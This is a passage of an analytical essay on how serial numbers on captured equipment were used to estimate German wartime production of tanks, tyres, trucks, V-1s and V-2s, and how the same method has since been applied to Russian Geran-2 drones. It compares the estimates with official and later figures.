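| Up to 25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76 and above | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

If the assemblers had used every number, each quarter of a block would contain close to 25% of the numbers found. For the Mark II, the share falls from 42% in the first quarter to 10% in the last, so the assemblers must have stopped before the end of many blocks.

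Ruggles and Brodie call the correction relatively simple but do not show it. One way to do it is to assume that assemblers used every number in the first quarter of each block they started. The 42% of the Mark II sample that falls in the first quarter then represents 25 tanks per block, so the whole sample represents 25/0.42, or about 60. Treating every block as full would have overstated Mark II production by about two-thirds. The same calculation gives about 68 tanks per block for the Mark I and around 85 for the Marks III and IV.

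If assemblers had also skipped some of the low numbers, even these corrected figures would be too high. The analysts could check this separately by estimating engine production from the engines' own serial numbers and comparing it with the total for tanks.

The first tank report gave annual production by type for 1939 to 1942. Allied intelligence then believed that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in total, but the analysts concluded from the serial numbers that it had built no more than 14,000. For 1942 alone, they cut the estimate from about 18,000 tanks to 3,400. Ruggles and Brodie blame the inflated figures on German propaganda, which had turned the quick victories in Poland and France into a myth of invincibility.

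The blog post *Economic Intelligence* raises the possibility that the work on markings was partly a cover for Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies obtained by decrypting German messages, which was still secret when Ruggles and Brodie published. But Allied intelligence would hardly have accepted an estimate of tank production five times too high if Ultra had supplied precise figures. Decrypted messages may still have helped with particular weapons, but the post offers no evidence that they did.

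### Breaking the assemblers' codes

After 1940, three-letter codes replaced the assemblers' names on German tanks. The chassis numbers were still readable, but the codes could have hidden which factories built the tanks, information that the people choosing bombing targets wanted. However, the assemblers replaced only the name and usually left other markings that identified them.

Some German firms made their nameplates from copper and others from plastic, steel or zinc, and each firm had its own style of lettering. Most kept the same kind of plate when they replaced their names with codes, so an analyst could match a coded plate to an older one with a name on it. Krupp's factory at Magdeburg filed its name and trademark off the old plate and stamped the new code, "bqo", in their place.

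A few firms did change their plates, but some of these continued to number their tanks in bands that the analysts had already linked to them. Every new tank also had to pass an army inspection, and the inspector at the plant stamped it with a personal number that stayed the same when the codes came in. If an inspector's number appeared on tanks with a company's name before 1940 and on tanks with a code afterwards, the analysts could match the code to the company.

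One or two identifications came from a German tank's log book in which someone had written the assembler's name instead of its code. Even if the tank was missing, its chassis number showed which band of numbers the assembler used, and other tanks in that band had the code.

### Gearboxes and other components

Chassis numbers were hard to use because the series had many breaks, and analysts needed a large sample just to find the breaks. When they looked more closely at captured tanks, they found that gearbox numbers were more useful, because the gearboxes for each type of tank were numbered in one or two unbroken series.

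If a series is unbroken, a single recent number is enough to indicate the total. Some gearboxes would have gone to repair shops as replacements, so the analysts deducted an allowance for these to estimate the number of new tanks. They could update the production estimate as well from one fairly new tank as from a large sample of new chassis numbers. By January 1945 they had a figure for Mark V production in November 1944.

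Guns, radiators, turret motors and wheels provided further series of numbers. Components also helped analysts date a tank's assembly, because the chassis showed only the year and, late in the war, sometimes lacked even that. If a tank captured in December 1944 had parts with inspection dates from June to October, the factory had probably assembled it in November. A replacement part could mislead the analyst, but its date would usually stand out from the others.

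The same dates showed how long parts waited before assembly and how long a finished tank took to reach the front. Bomber planners needed to know this because losing a factory would not reduce an army's supply of tanks at the front for some time if it had months of parts in storage and tanks in transit.

### The Panther estimate

Just before the Normandy landings in June 1944, army intelligence became concerned about rumours that Germany was building the Mark V tank, or Panther, in large numbers. The analysts had two Panthers to examine. Soviet forces had captured one, and its markings suggested assembly in March 1943. Western Allied forces had captured the other, which the analysts dated to February 1944. Ruggles and Brodie say this tank came from Sicily, but the fighting there had ended in August 1943, so either the place or the date is wrong. Only a wrong date would affect the estimate,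 by assigning it to the wrong month.

The analysts concentrated on the bogie wheels, which run along the inside of a tank's tracks and had rubber tyres. Ruggles and Brodie counted 48 of them on each Panther. The tyre study had already shown how the rubber companies numbered their moulds.

All 48 tyres on the older tank came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared between three and eight times. The plant evidently had nine moulds for this tyre. If it had been using a tenth mould at the same rate, the chance that none of the 48 tyres came from it would have been less than 1%.

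The newer tank had tyres from three companies. For one of them the analysts had about 20 tyres, with a highest mould number of 77 and an average gap of about 3, so they estimated that the company had about 80 moulds. The standard formula gives almost the same answer:

m(1 + 1/k) − 1 = 77 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 = 79.85

The formula is strictly for items that can appear only once in a sample, but one mould can make several of the tyres on a tank. Correcting for this changes the result by only about half a mould.

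Ruggles and Brodie also worked out how far off their estimate of 80 moulds might be. If the numbering had no gaps, there must have been at least 77 moulds, so the estimate could be at most 4% too high. They put the chance that it was less than 10% too low at 13 in 14, because if there were 88 moulds, the chance that all 20 tyres would come from the first 77 is (77/88)^20, or about 1 in 14.

Ruggles and Brodie argue that twenty tyres from one tank are close to a random sample of the moulds, even if they all came from a single delivery, because a plant working at capacity uses all its moulds at about the same rate. The fairly even spread of numbers on the older tank supports this. A bigger problem is that some moulds may have worn out. If the company had not reused their numbers, the highest number would reflect every mould it had ever had, and the estimate would overstate how many were still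 working.

The analysts then estimated tank production from the number of moulds in two ways. First, they asked British manufacturers how many bogie-wheel tyres such a set of moulds could produce, subtracted a percentage for replacements and assumed that the rest went to new tanks. Second, they counted the moulds for wheels on the Mark III, IV and VI. They had already estimated production of those tanks from serial numbers, so they could calculate the ratio of moulds to tanks and apply it to the Panther. Both methods gave about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, and German records later showed that the figure was 276.

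Both methods started from the same count of Panther moulds, so their agreement supports the conversion from moulds to tanks but cannot reveal an error in the count. Readers cannot repeat the calculation because Ruggles and Brodie do not give the number of moulds at the other two companies, the output of each mould or the allowance for replacements. The method also assumed that factories were assembling tanks as fast as the supply of wheels allowed. Even so, the Western Allies learned from it to expect more Panthers than they had planned for.

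### Trucks, ammunition, flying bombs and rockets

At first, field teams copied markings more or less indiscriminately and often missed the useful ones. After the tank work, the analysts gave them printed forms with spaces for 40 to 50 groups of markings on each kind of equipment, and manuals with photographs of each. Staff in London charted new markings as they arrived so that they would immediately notice anything inconsistent with an earlier estimate.

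The truck industry was harder to analyze than the tank industry because nearly 50 manufacturers made more than 70 models. The analysts used about 4,000 markings, three-quarters of them from captured documents. Their April 1944 report gave each maker's annual output of each model for 1940 to 1942. Guns needed much smaller samples, because one gun could have as many as six components with serial numbers. However, the analysts could not identify some of the gun factories because of the makers' codes.

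The important marking on ammunition was the date of assembly, which every round showed to the exact day. Prisoners and agents had suggested that the German army was running short, which would make the ammunition industry a good bombing target. To check, the analysts compared the assembly dates with the time of capture. If the army was short of ammunition, it should have been firing rounds soon after the factories made them. For all but a few types, the interval was long enough to show ample stocks. The shortages later turned out to come from transport problems in particular areas, and the Allies stopped considering the industry as a bombing target.

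V-1 flying bomb production was harder to estimate. The final assemblies had serial numbers, but the numbering was too complicated to solve with the available sample, so the analysts relied on components such as fuel controls, as they had relied on wheels for the Panther. The component series consistently showed production rising steeply, yet the Germans were launching far fewer flying bombs than this implied. The Allies could not explain the difference during the war. The cause was a shortage of sheet metal, which held back final assembly while component production continued.

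The V-2 rocket was easier to analyze because its makers numbered complete rockets in one simple series and put the number on several components. The rockets had no assembly date, so the analysts placed assembly between the latest date on any component and the day the rocket fell. Their first estimate used only seven rockets, and their most thorough one used 25. They could report on a period of production about two weeks after it ended.

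The analysts began studying the V-2 well before the first one hit England, after an experimental rocket came down in Sweden and the Allies flew the wreckage to England. It had more than 200 sets of markings but almost nothing to identify the manufacturers. One large part, the opening for the jet, had a tiny inspector's stamp with the number 109. The analysts' file of markings, sorted by inspector, showed the same stamp on some heavy shells with the maker's code "aux".

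A second file, sorted by maker, listed many other kinds of ammunition with the code "aux" and the stamps of several more inspectors. Before the codes came in, some of those inspectors had stamped goods with the symbol "P*". A few of those goods dated from 1938, when only one firm, Polte in Magdeburg, made certain special types of ammunition. Evidence found after the war confirmed that Polte had made the rocket part.

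## How accurate the wartime estimates were against German records

After the war the Allies obtained production figures from the German armaments ministry, usually called the Speer Ministry after its head, Albert Speer. Ruggles and Brodie compared many of the serial-number estimates with these figures. The table shows the comparisons they published, with every error recalculated as a percentage of the German figure. A plus sign means the estimate was too high. The last column gives Allied intelligence's estimate from other methods, where there is one.

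| Equipment and period | Serial-number estimate | German figure | Error | Other Allied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% | 1,000 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% | 1,550 |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% | 1,550 |
| Panthers, February 1944 | 270 | 276 | −2% | – |
| Truck and car tyres per month, early 1943 | 147,000 | 159,700 | −8% | – |
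| Aircraft tyres per month, early 1943 | 28,500 | 26,400 | +8% | – |
| *All these tyres* | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% | 900,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Light trucks, 1942 | 16,500 | 14,436 | +14% | – |
| Medium trucks, 1942 | 62,300 | 53,439 | +17% | – |
| Heavy trucks, 1942 | 18,500 | 11,952 | +55% | – |
| *All trucks, 1942* | 97,300 | 79,827 | +22% | about 200,000 |
| Half-tracks, 1941 | 7,800 | 8,436 | −8% | – |
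| Half-tracks, 1942 | 9,600 | 10,150 | −5% | – |
| Half-tracks, 1943 | 17,000 | 16,971 | 0% | – |
| Half-tracks, 1944 | 14,500 | 17,134 | −15% | – |
| *All half-tracks, 1941–44* | 48,900 | 52,691 | −7% | – |
| Pak 40 anti-tank guns, 1942 | 2,200 | 2,112 | +4% | – |
| KwK 40 tank guns, 1944 | 3,300 | 3,360 | −2% | – |
| KwK 42 tank guns, 1944 | 3,350 | 4,210 | −20% | – |
| Assault guns, 1940 and 1941 | not given | not given | −18% | – |
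| Assault guns, 1942 | not given | not given | −71% | – |
| Assault guns, 1943 | not given | not given | −62% | – |
| V-1 flying bombs, before the first launch | 13,000 | about 12,000 | +8% | – |
| V-1 flying bombs, June and July 1944 | 18,000 | at most 6,000 | at least +200% | – |
| V-2 rockets, to 15 September 1944 | at least 670 | 1,900 | −65% | – |
| V-2 rockets, to 29 October | 1,030 | 900 | +14% | – |
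| V-2 rockets, to 24 November | 700 | 600 | +17% | – |
| V-2 rockets, to 16 January 1945 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0% | – |
| V-2 rockets, to 15 February | 700 | 700 | 0% | – |

Excluding totals, 26 estimates can be compared with German figures. Thirteen were within 10% of the German figure, and 20 were within about 20%. The other six were off by more than a third.

Three of these six estimates were too high: tanks in June 1940, heavy trucks in 1942 and V-1s in the summer of 1944. Ruggles and Brodie write that all the large errors were underestimates, but they are referring to a chart of yearly estimates for separate models, which leaves out the V-1. They also judge that more than 90% of the estimates on the chart had errors too small to matter, but they don't say how large an error would have mattered.

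Ruggles and Brodie report an error of about 35% for heavy trucks, but they divided by the estimate instead of the German figure. Dividing by the German figure gives 55%. The German figure may be at fault, though, because when they checked the estimates for individual truck plants against the plants' own records, the estimates almost never exceeded actual production. They suspect that the ministry counted only trucks built for the armed forces. If so, the estimates covered more trucks than the official total did, and the true error could be much smaller.

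Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 22% error in the truck figures. The sample contained slightly more than 1% of 1942 production, which is at least 800 trucks. Even divided among 70 models, a random sample of that size should give a total with a typical error of one or two per cent, because errors for different models largely cancel. The rest must come mainly from something else, such as unused serial numbers or a difference in what the two sides counted.

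The half-track estimates may have been biased because the sample included too few recently built vehicles, a problem in many samples. The largest error was for 1944, and the report came out in March 1945, when few vehicles built in the last months of 1944 could have reached the analysts.

The analysts also estimated each factory's share of production fairly well. For Panthers in 1944, they estimated that MAN built 40%, while the German figure was 35%. Their estimates were 29% for Daimler-Benz and 28% for the Hanover firm MNH, and the German figure for each was 31%.

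### The claim of 246 tanks a month

Popular accounts usually leave out most of this record and give a single, remarkably accurate estimate. They report that Allied statisticians put German production between June 1940 and September 1942 at 246 tanks a month, compared with 1,400 from conventional intelligence and 245 in German records (for example, Statistical Consultants Ltd, *The German Tank Problem*, 2010).

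The claim is commonly credited to "How a statistical formula won the war", a column by Gavyn Davies that the *Guardian* published on 20 July 2006. A reading list in the Danish science magazine Aktuel Naturvidenskab (2013) puts the column next to Ruggles and Brodie's paper. The paper contains neither 246 nor 245 as a monthly average, but both follow from its three rows of tank figures:

serial-number estimates: (169 + 244 + 327) / 3 = 246.7

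German records: (122 + 271 + 342) / 3 = 245

conventional intelligence: (1,000 + 1,550 + 1,550) / 3 = 1,367

All three popular figures match if someone cut 246.7 to 246 and rounded 1,367 to 1,400. Three separate figures are very unlikely to agree this well by accident.

The averages make the method look far more accurate than it was, because the errors partly cancel. The estimate was 47 tanks too high in the first row, 27 too low in the second and 15 too low in the third. These errors sum to +5, so the average is off by less than two tanks a month. The typical error in a single row was about 30 tanks, or 12% of average output.

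The three rows also do not cover all 28 months from June 1940 to September 1942. Ruggles and Brodie introduce them as average monthly production for 1940 to 1942 but label each with a single month, so it is unclear whether each figure describes that month or a longer period around it. Either way, the near-perfect match depends on errors in opposite directions offsetting each other.

Now I Know's *Tanks for the Info* instead gives an estimate of 255 tanks a month and a true figure of 256, and credits the *Guardian* for the story of the serial numbers. Jalopnik's *How Allied Forces Used Tank Serial Numbers To Defeat The Germans* repeats both figures and credits the *Guardian* and Now I Know. Neither article explains where the figures come from, and they cannot be calculated from the three rows. They may be a copying mistake. Scientific American prints the three rows instead.

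Putting tank numbers straight into the standard formula, as many retellings also suggest the statisticians did, could produce badly wrong estimates. The chassis numbers of the first Panther version are an example. *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)* reports that four manufacturers built 842 of these tanks in 1943. MAN's numbers began at 210001, Daimler-Benz's at 211001, Henschel's at 212001 and MNH's at 213001. The highest was 213220.

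With a large sample, the formula for a series with an unknown start would therefore give about 3,200 tanks, almost four times the true number. An analyst who recognised the four bands would come close to the right answer, but could still count slightly too many tanks because MAN had skipped 12 numbers in the middle of its band.

### The missing assault guns

The wartime analysts knew about bands, but they could not correct for equipment that nobody had sampled. This was the main reason they underestimated assault guns, turretless armoured vehicles built on tank chassis. According to Ruggles and Brodie, the field teams neglected these vehicles in favour of tanks, and one collector was known as "Panther-happy". The analysts had no markings for many types of assault gun, and the teams never corrected this.

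The estimates therefore left out many vehicles. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* (2016), a compilation from reference books on German armour, lists 3,011 assault guns with 7.5 cm guns that the army accepted in 1943. If the analysts missed 62% of them, they missed nearly 1,900 vehicles, more than the 1,768 Panthers the army accepted that year.

The official tank figures evidently exclude assault guns, which makes the tank estimates look better. In August 1942 the army accepted 323 Mark III, Mark IV and Tiger tanks and 80 assault guns. These alone total 403, but the official tank figure for the month is 342.

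By a rough calculation, including assault guns would make the August 1942 estimate 15% too low instead of 4%. Germany produced about 66 assault guns a month in 1942, and with an error of −71% the analysts would have estimated about 19. Adding these numbers to the August figures gives an estimate of 346 against actual production of 408.

The analysts' separate estimates of gun production contradicted their estimates for assault guns. Ruggles and Brodie report that people knew at the time that the assault-gun estimates were doubtful, and that the gun estimates turned out to reflect the true level of production. But nobody adopted the higher figure from the gun estimates.

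A reliable count of Panthers would also have shown that the estimate of 3,350 KwK 42 guns for 1944 was too low. Every Panther carried one of these guns, and *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists 3,777 Panthers that the army accepted that year, so 3,350 guns would not have been enough to equip them, even without any spares.

### The V-2's separate series of test rockets

The first V-2 report was too low for a similar reason. By 15 September 1944 Germany had built about 1,900 rockets, but the analysts estimated only 670. Ruggles and Brodie attribute the difference of 1,230 to early experimental rockets, which had their own series of numbers. The Germans used these up in tests, so their numbers could not appear in the wreckage in England or Belgium.

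The estimate of 670 was far too low for all V-2s ever built, although the analysts called it a minimum. It may have been about right for the rockets built for use against cities, but the German ministry's total does not count those separately, so it cannot be used to check the estimate for them.

For the next four periods combined, the analysts estimated 3,530 rockets, 7% more than the German figure of 3,300. Two of the four estimates matched exactly, which Ruggles and Brodie present as evidence that the method was correct.

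Those exact matches are probably partly due to luck and rounding. The most thorough V-2 study used only 25 rockets. In a series of roughly 4,000, that would leave about 160 unseen numbers, on average, between each rocket and the next, so an estimate of a single month's output of 700 could easily be off by 100 or more. The German figures are also round hundreds, so they may not be exact counts.

### Why the V-1 estimate was three times too high

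By contrast, the analysts overestimated V-1 production. They estimated 18,000 flying bombs for June and July 1944, but the true figure was probably no more than 6,000.

According to Ruggles and Brodie, a shortage of sheet metal held V-1 assembly to about 3,000 a month, half the planned peak of 6,000. The analysts had counted parts and assumed that assembly was keeping pace, as someone counting AI dies might assume that each one soon becomes a finished accelerator.

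The same assumption had worked for the Panther because the factories were assembling tanks about as fast as the supply of wheels allowed. A parts-based estimate can therefore be very good or very bad, and an analyst cannot tell which from the numbers on the parts without also knowing whether some other part is scarcer.

Sheet metal may not be the whole explanation. An estimate of 18,000 in two months implies enough parts for 9,000 flying bombs a month, 50 percent more than the planned peak. Ruggles and Brodie maintain that the component estimates were correct. If they were, the makers must have far exceeded the plan, perhaps to supply spares and replace rejected parts. Otherwise, the analysts overestimated the parts as well.

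The low launch rate could have warned the analysts that production was low, but it had another plausible explanation. The military historian Steven Zaloga describes in *V-1 Flying Bomb* how Allied bombing forced the Germans to abandon their original launch sites for simpler ones with a lower rate of fire. The Germans could therefore have been building V-1s faster than they could launch them and stockpiling the rest.

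The estimate for the period before the first launch in June 1944 appears much more accurate, at 13,000 against 12,000, but that accuracy is doubtful. Ruggles and Brodie took the figure of 12,000 from documents and interviews because the Speer Ministry's V-1 statistics were too inconsistent with reports from the assembly plants to use. Zaloga lists only 6,676 V-1s for the first half of 1944 and says that quantity production began only in March.

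If Zaloga is right and earlier output was small, the estimate of 13,000 was already about twice the true figure. In that case, either parts production had exceeded assembly well before the summer, or the component estimates had been too high from the start.

The two German figures might also describe different stages of production. Factories sent V-1s in parts, as fuselages, engines, wings and warheads, to air force depots, which assembled some of the parts. Field depots in France added the autopilot and compass, and the launch crews finished the assembly. A record of fuselages leaving a factory could therefore differ considerably from a record of weapons ready to fire, though nobody has shown that this accounts for the gap between 6,676 and 12,000.

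Ruggles and Brodie thought that the analysts would eventually have noticed the error, because the component makers would have cut their output to match assembly. They believed this did not happen because V-1 production ended only about three months after the shortage began. But Zaloga's figures show production continuing into 1945, with more than 17,000 V-1s built in the second half of 1944. The programme's short life is therefore a weak explanation for why the error went uncorrected.

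### How much the official figures can establish

Even for tanks, the German figure depends on the stage of production being counted. The wartime estimate for February 1944 was 270 Panthers. This was 2% below the 276 that Ruggles and Brodie give, 2% above the 266 that *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists as produced, 5% above the 256 it lists as accepted by the army, and 13% above the 238 that *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)* lists as going to the troops that month.

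The analysts were estimating tank assembly, so 276 and 266 are the most suitable comparisons. The estimate is impressive against either figure. But the two differ by more than the error that Ruggles and Brodie report, so the figures cannot show that the analysts were accurate to within 2%.

The tyre comparison has a different weakness, because the estimates covered January to March 1943 and the German figures are monthly averages for the whole year. Ruggles and Brodie defend the comparison by saying that production was steady throughout 1943. They also report that the estimates for individual tyre plants tended to be slightly high, probably because some makers numbered motorcycle tyres in the same series as the others. These high estimates are hard to reconcile with a total that was 6% too low, unless output rose later in the year or the analysts missed some production at other plants.

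Ruggles and Brodie were also not neutral judges, because their paper recommends a method Ruggles had helped develop. They chose which comparisons to give as numbers and left the rest as unlabelled points on a chart. Still, they reported the embarrassing failures to estimate assault gun and V-1 production, and in most cases they gave enough detail for a reader to recalculate the errors.

Later production lists allow a partial check of their account. The monthly figures in *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* add up to about 3,950 tanks for 1942, excluding command tanks and the Czech-designed 38(t), so the first tank report's estimate of 3,400 was at least 14% too low.

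The serial-number and conventional estimates were made at different times, so comparing them needs some care. The conventional tank figures come from *Munitions Record No. 24*, which set out the combined view of British and American agencies on 10 August 1942. Its figure for that month must therefore have been a current rate or a forecast. The embassy's analysts started later, so they had more captured material. But when the first tank report came out, the accepted conventional estimate for 1942 was still more than four times the true figure.

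The improvement is too large for these doubts to matter much. Conventional estimates of tank production were about eight times too high for June 1940, nearly six times too high for June 1941 and four and a half times too high for August 1942. For tyres they were five to six times too high, and for trucks two and a half times, if the ministry's count was complete. The serial-number estimates for the same goods were off by between 4% and 39%.

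The method's main achievement was therefore to correct several-fold errors, which didn't require much precision. Its worst result for tanks was for June 1940, when its estimate was too high by 47 tanks a month and the conventional estimate was too high by 878.

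## Serial-number estimates since 1945

Since Ruggles and Brodie published their account in 1947, any arms maker has been able to read how consecutive serial numbers reveal its output. Russia has nonetheless put what appear to be consecutive numbers on the Geran-2, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia has launched thousands of them at Ukraine, and the number is often visible on the wreckage. Since 2023, journalists and analysts have used these numbers to estimate how many drones Russia makes.

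The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Each serial number begins with a letter that identifies the series, and the first drones, which Iran built, had the letter M. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) lists M205 and M214 in September 2022, M293 a month later and M1062 by May 2023. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) uses launch data to estimate that Russia had launched about 1,100 Shaheds before its own factory began deliveries, which is close to the May 2023 serial number. The launch data also cover the smaller Shahed-131, so the agreement may be partly luck.

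### The "Ы" series

In 2023 Russia began making the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, under a contract that called for 6,000 drones by September 2025. Serial numbers in Alabuga's main series begin with the Cyrillic letter Ы. Long War Journal reports Ы002 in early July 2023, Ы089 in early August and Ы421 on 29 October.

Most later sightings come from one Ukrainian outlet, Defense Express, whose reports other publications repeat. Online.UA's *How many Shahed drones does Russia manufacture* reports that the series had passed 2,600 by 11 February 2024. *Shahed production in Russia hits 2,000 drones monthly* (Polonska, 2024) gives Ы7069 for late October 2024 and Ы11934 for 21 December, the second from a news agency's photograph of wreckage. The highest number is Ы30000, reported on 15 July 2025 in *Ukraine downs 30,000th Shahed* (Polonska, 2025).

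As with the dated German tyres, the rise between two sightings gives the rate of production, provided that Alabuga used every number.

| Date | Highest "Ы" number | Increase | Days | Implied monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2023 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 29 October 2023 | 421 | 419 | about 115 | 110 |
| 11 February 2024 | above 2,600 | about 2,180 | 105 | 630 |
| Late October 2024 | 7,069 | about 4,470 | about 257 | 530 |
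| 21 December 2024 | 11,934 | 4,865 | about 57 | 2,600 |
| 15 July 2025 | 30,000 | 18,066 | 206 | 2,700 |

The standard formula does not apply because these are single drones, not samples of a known size. One recent gearbox number was enough for the wartime analysts, and a single drone would likewise be enough if it were newly built. But a drone that has spent months in storage has a low serial number for its date.

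This probably happened in October 2023. Long War Journal calculated that if Alabuga had made only about 400 drones by then, it was roughly half a year behind schedule, but warned that 400 was a minimum. By February the series had passed 2,600, well above the 1,932 drones that the contract required by that month. Alabuga could have sped up enormously over the winter, but Ы421 was more likely an old drone. Without that sighting, the average from July to February is about 350 a month, and the apparent slowdown in 2024 disappears.

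The jump at the end of 2024 is harder to judge. Polonska put output at about 2,000 a month by then, but subtracting the two serial numbers gives between 2,400 and 2,900, depending on the day of the October sighting. Either figure means production multiplied within a few weeks, unless Alabuga skipped some numbers or the October drone was also old.

### Drones from other series

According to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Kupol plant in Izhevsk joined Alabuga in making the drones in 2023, marking its own version with the letter К. Long War Journal had noticed the serial number K027 that year but did not know what the letter meant.

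By 11 February 2024, the Ы series had passed 2,600 and Izhevsk's К series had passed 1,600. Izhevsk therefore accounted for nearly two-fifths of the numbers in the two series, which an estimate of Russia's total based on the Ы series alone would have missed. Alabuga later added the Ъ and Э series, and Izhevsk added КБ and КЦ.

In December 2024 Polonska wrote that the К and КБ series were no longer appearing, but seven months later listed both among Izhevsk's products. CSIS describes drones from the plant with a new type of antenna at the end of 2025. Izhevsk may have paused production, but it is at least as likely that nobody had published photographs of its drones for a while. The wartime analysts had missed many assault guns for the same reason.

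### The lag between making and launching

Some drones also show when they were made. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia’s Shahed stockpile is exploding* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian government, compared these dates with attack dates and found that Shaheds usually arrived 5 to 15 days after manufacture. At 2,700 drones a month, a factory makes roughly 450 to 1,300 in that time, so the serial numbers on the newest wreckage would be that far behind the factory's latest.

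The lag affects the monthly rates only if it changes, because a constant lag shifts both ends of an interval equally. If the drone from late October 2024 was 30 days old and the one from 21 December was 10 days old, Russia would have made the 4,865 drones between them in about 77 days instead of 57. The rate would then fall from 2,600 a month to 1,900, which is close to Polonska's figure.

Beskrestnov's dates are from 2026, and the lag may well have been longer and less regular before then. Albright and colleagues found that, for about a year, two or three lighter months tended to follow a month of heavy attacks. They suggest that the army may have been saving drones for large raids, or that deliveries from Alabuga fluctuated.

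Beskrestnov concluded from the short lag that Russia could not be building up large stocks. Two months later, however, Ukrainian military intelligence put the stock of Geran drones of all types at about 6,200, according to *Russia has accumulated more than 6 thousand "Geran" drones* (2026). The stock may have grown over the summer because launches of long-range drones fell from a record 8,150 in May to nearly 5,000 in July (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile*, 2026). Russia may also launch some new drones while older ones stay in storage, so recent dates on wreckage would not be evidence against a stockpile.

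A serial-number estimate includes stored drones as long as newer drones turn up in the wreckage, whereas a count of launches leaves them out.

### Checking the estimates for 2023 and 2024

In December 2024 CNN reported that Alabuga had made 2,738 Shahed-type drones in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024 (summarised in Kyiv Independent, *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant*, 2024). United24 Media (2024) attributes both figures to Ukrainian Defence Intelligence, so they are another outside estimate, although their precision suggests factory records.

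To compare them with the serial numbers, one has to work out where the Ы series stood at the end of each period. Drawing straight lines between the sightings gives:

end of 2023: 421 + 63 days × 20.8 a day ≈ 1,700

end of September 2024: 2,600 + 232 days × 17.4 a day ≈ 6,600

The series rose by about 4,900 in the first nine months of 2024. Leaving out the doubtful October 2023 sighting would move about 400 drones from 2024 into 2023 without changing the total.

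Albright and colleagues base a third estimate on the Ukrainian air force's daily counts of launches. They start with about 4,000 drones launched by the end of 2023 and subtract the 1,100 launched before Alabuga's first deliveries, which leaves 2,900. Alabuga had received about 600 of these from Iran in pieces. In 2024 Russia launched another 3,550 by the end of August and 1,131 in the first 26 days of September.

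| Basis | 2023 | January–September 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ы" serial numbers | 1,700 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| Ukrainian intelligence, via CNN | 2,738 | 5,760 | 8,498 |
| Launches | 2,900 | 4,700 | 7,600 |
| Contract schedule | 1,932 | 2,034 | 3,966 |

The total estimated from serial numbers is 22% below the Ukrainian figure. Most of the gap comes from 2023, for which the serial-number estimate is 38% lower, compared with 15% lower for 2024. Skipped numbers cannot explain the gap, because they would make the serial-number estimate too high.

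One possible reason is that the 600 drones from Iranian kits were numbered in a separate series. CSIS writes that Alabuga's first drones, assembled from Iranian parts, had the letter Ы. But the contract scheduled the kits for January to July 2023, and Ы002 did not turn up until July. If the kits were numbered separately, adding them and allowing ten days for the lag raises the serial-number estimate for 2023 to about 2,500, within 10% of the Ukrainian figure.

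The Ukrainian figure might instead include drones from Izhevsk, although CNN gave it as Alabuga's output. By February 2024, the К series alone was long enough to account for the difference for 2023. The launch figures certainly mix the two factories, because Albright and colleagues credit Alabuga with every drone that did not come from Iran. The launch figures also include some decoys, which Russia began launching in the summer of 2024, and omit any drones that Ukraine did not detect.

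The three estimates also may not be fully independent. Ukrainian intelligence examines the same wreckage that supplies the serial numbers, and could have used them in its estimate. Still, all three put 2024 output at more than twice the contract schedule. As with German tanks, the serial numbers were good enough to expose a very large error, here the early impression that Alabuga was falling behind.

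### The rise to 30,000

CNN gives no comparable figure for the next period, when the serial numbers rose from 11,934 to 30,000. In *Ukraine Shoots Down Russia’s 30,000th Shahed Drone, Slowing Alabuga’s Production Pace*, Khomenko (2025) takes the increase to mean about 18,000 new drones, which is correct only if Alabuga used every number.

Launch counts make that a little doubtful. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, estimates how many strike drones, excluding decoys, Russia launched each month. The estimates for January to June 2025 add up to about 13,300, or about 15,100 with half of July's. That is about 3,000 fewer than the increase in the Ы series, even though the launches include drones from every other series. Adding the last ten days of December would close only part of the gap.

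Anokhin's figures could be too low. Ukraine began publishing the number of strike drones only in September 2025, so for earlier months Anokhin assumed that they made up 59% of launches, the average share for the rest of the year. If the true share in the first half of the year was 70% and there were no drones from other series, the gap would nearly vanish. Russia could also have put several thousand drones into storage.

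Or Alabuga could have skipped some numbers. German tank serial numbers came in bands that began at round numbers, and Ы30000 might be the first number in a new band. But a drone with such a memorable number is also more likely to make the news. The wartime analysts' gap test for unused numbers would work on a list of Ы numbers from the first half of 2025, which Ukraine's recovery teams may well have.

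Official statements do not settle the question. Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian Defence Intelligence, said Russia could make up to 2,700 Geran-2s a month, according to Ukrainian News' *Defense Intelligence of Defense Ministry tells about number of Shaheds*. That is almost exactly the rate estimated from serial numbers, but it is the capacity of all Russia's factories rather than their actual output, and it may be partly based on the same serial numbers.

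The closest thing to a producer's figure is a July 2025 statement by Alabuga's director, Timur Shagivaleev, who said on Russian military television that the plant was making nine times as many drones as originally planned. Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues (2025) note in *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory* that he did not specify a period and that actual output remained secret. The contract called for an average of 226 drones a month in 2024, and nine times that is about 2,030, a quarter below the serial-number rate. This estimate assumes that "originally planned" refers to the contract's 2024 average.

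Nobody has published factory records for the Geran-2 that could be used to check the estimates, as the Speer Ministry's figures were used to check the wartime ones. Gill and Spirling had no official total for the diplomatic cables either. The later estimates can therefore be compared with one another, but their errors are unknown.

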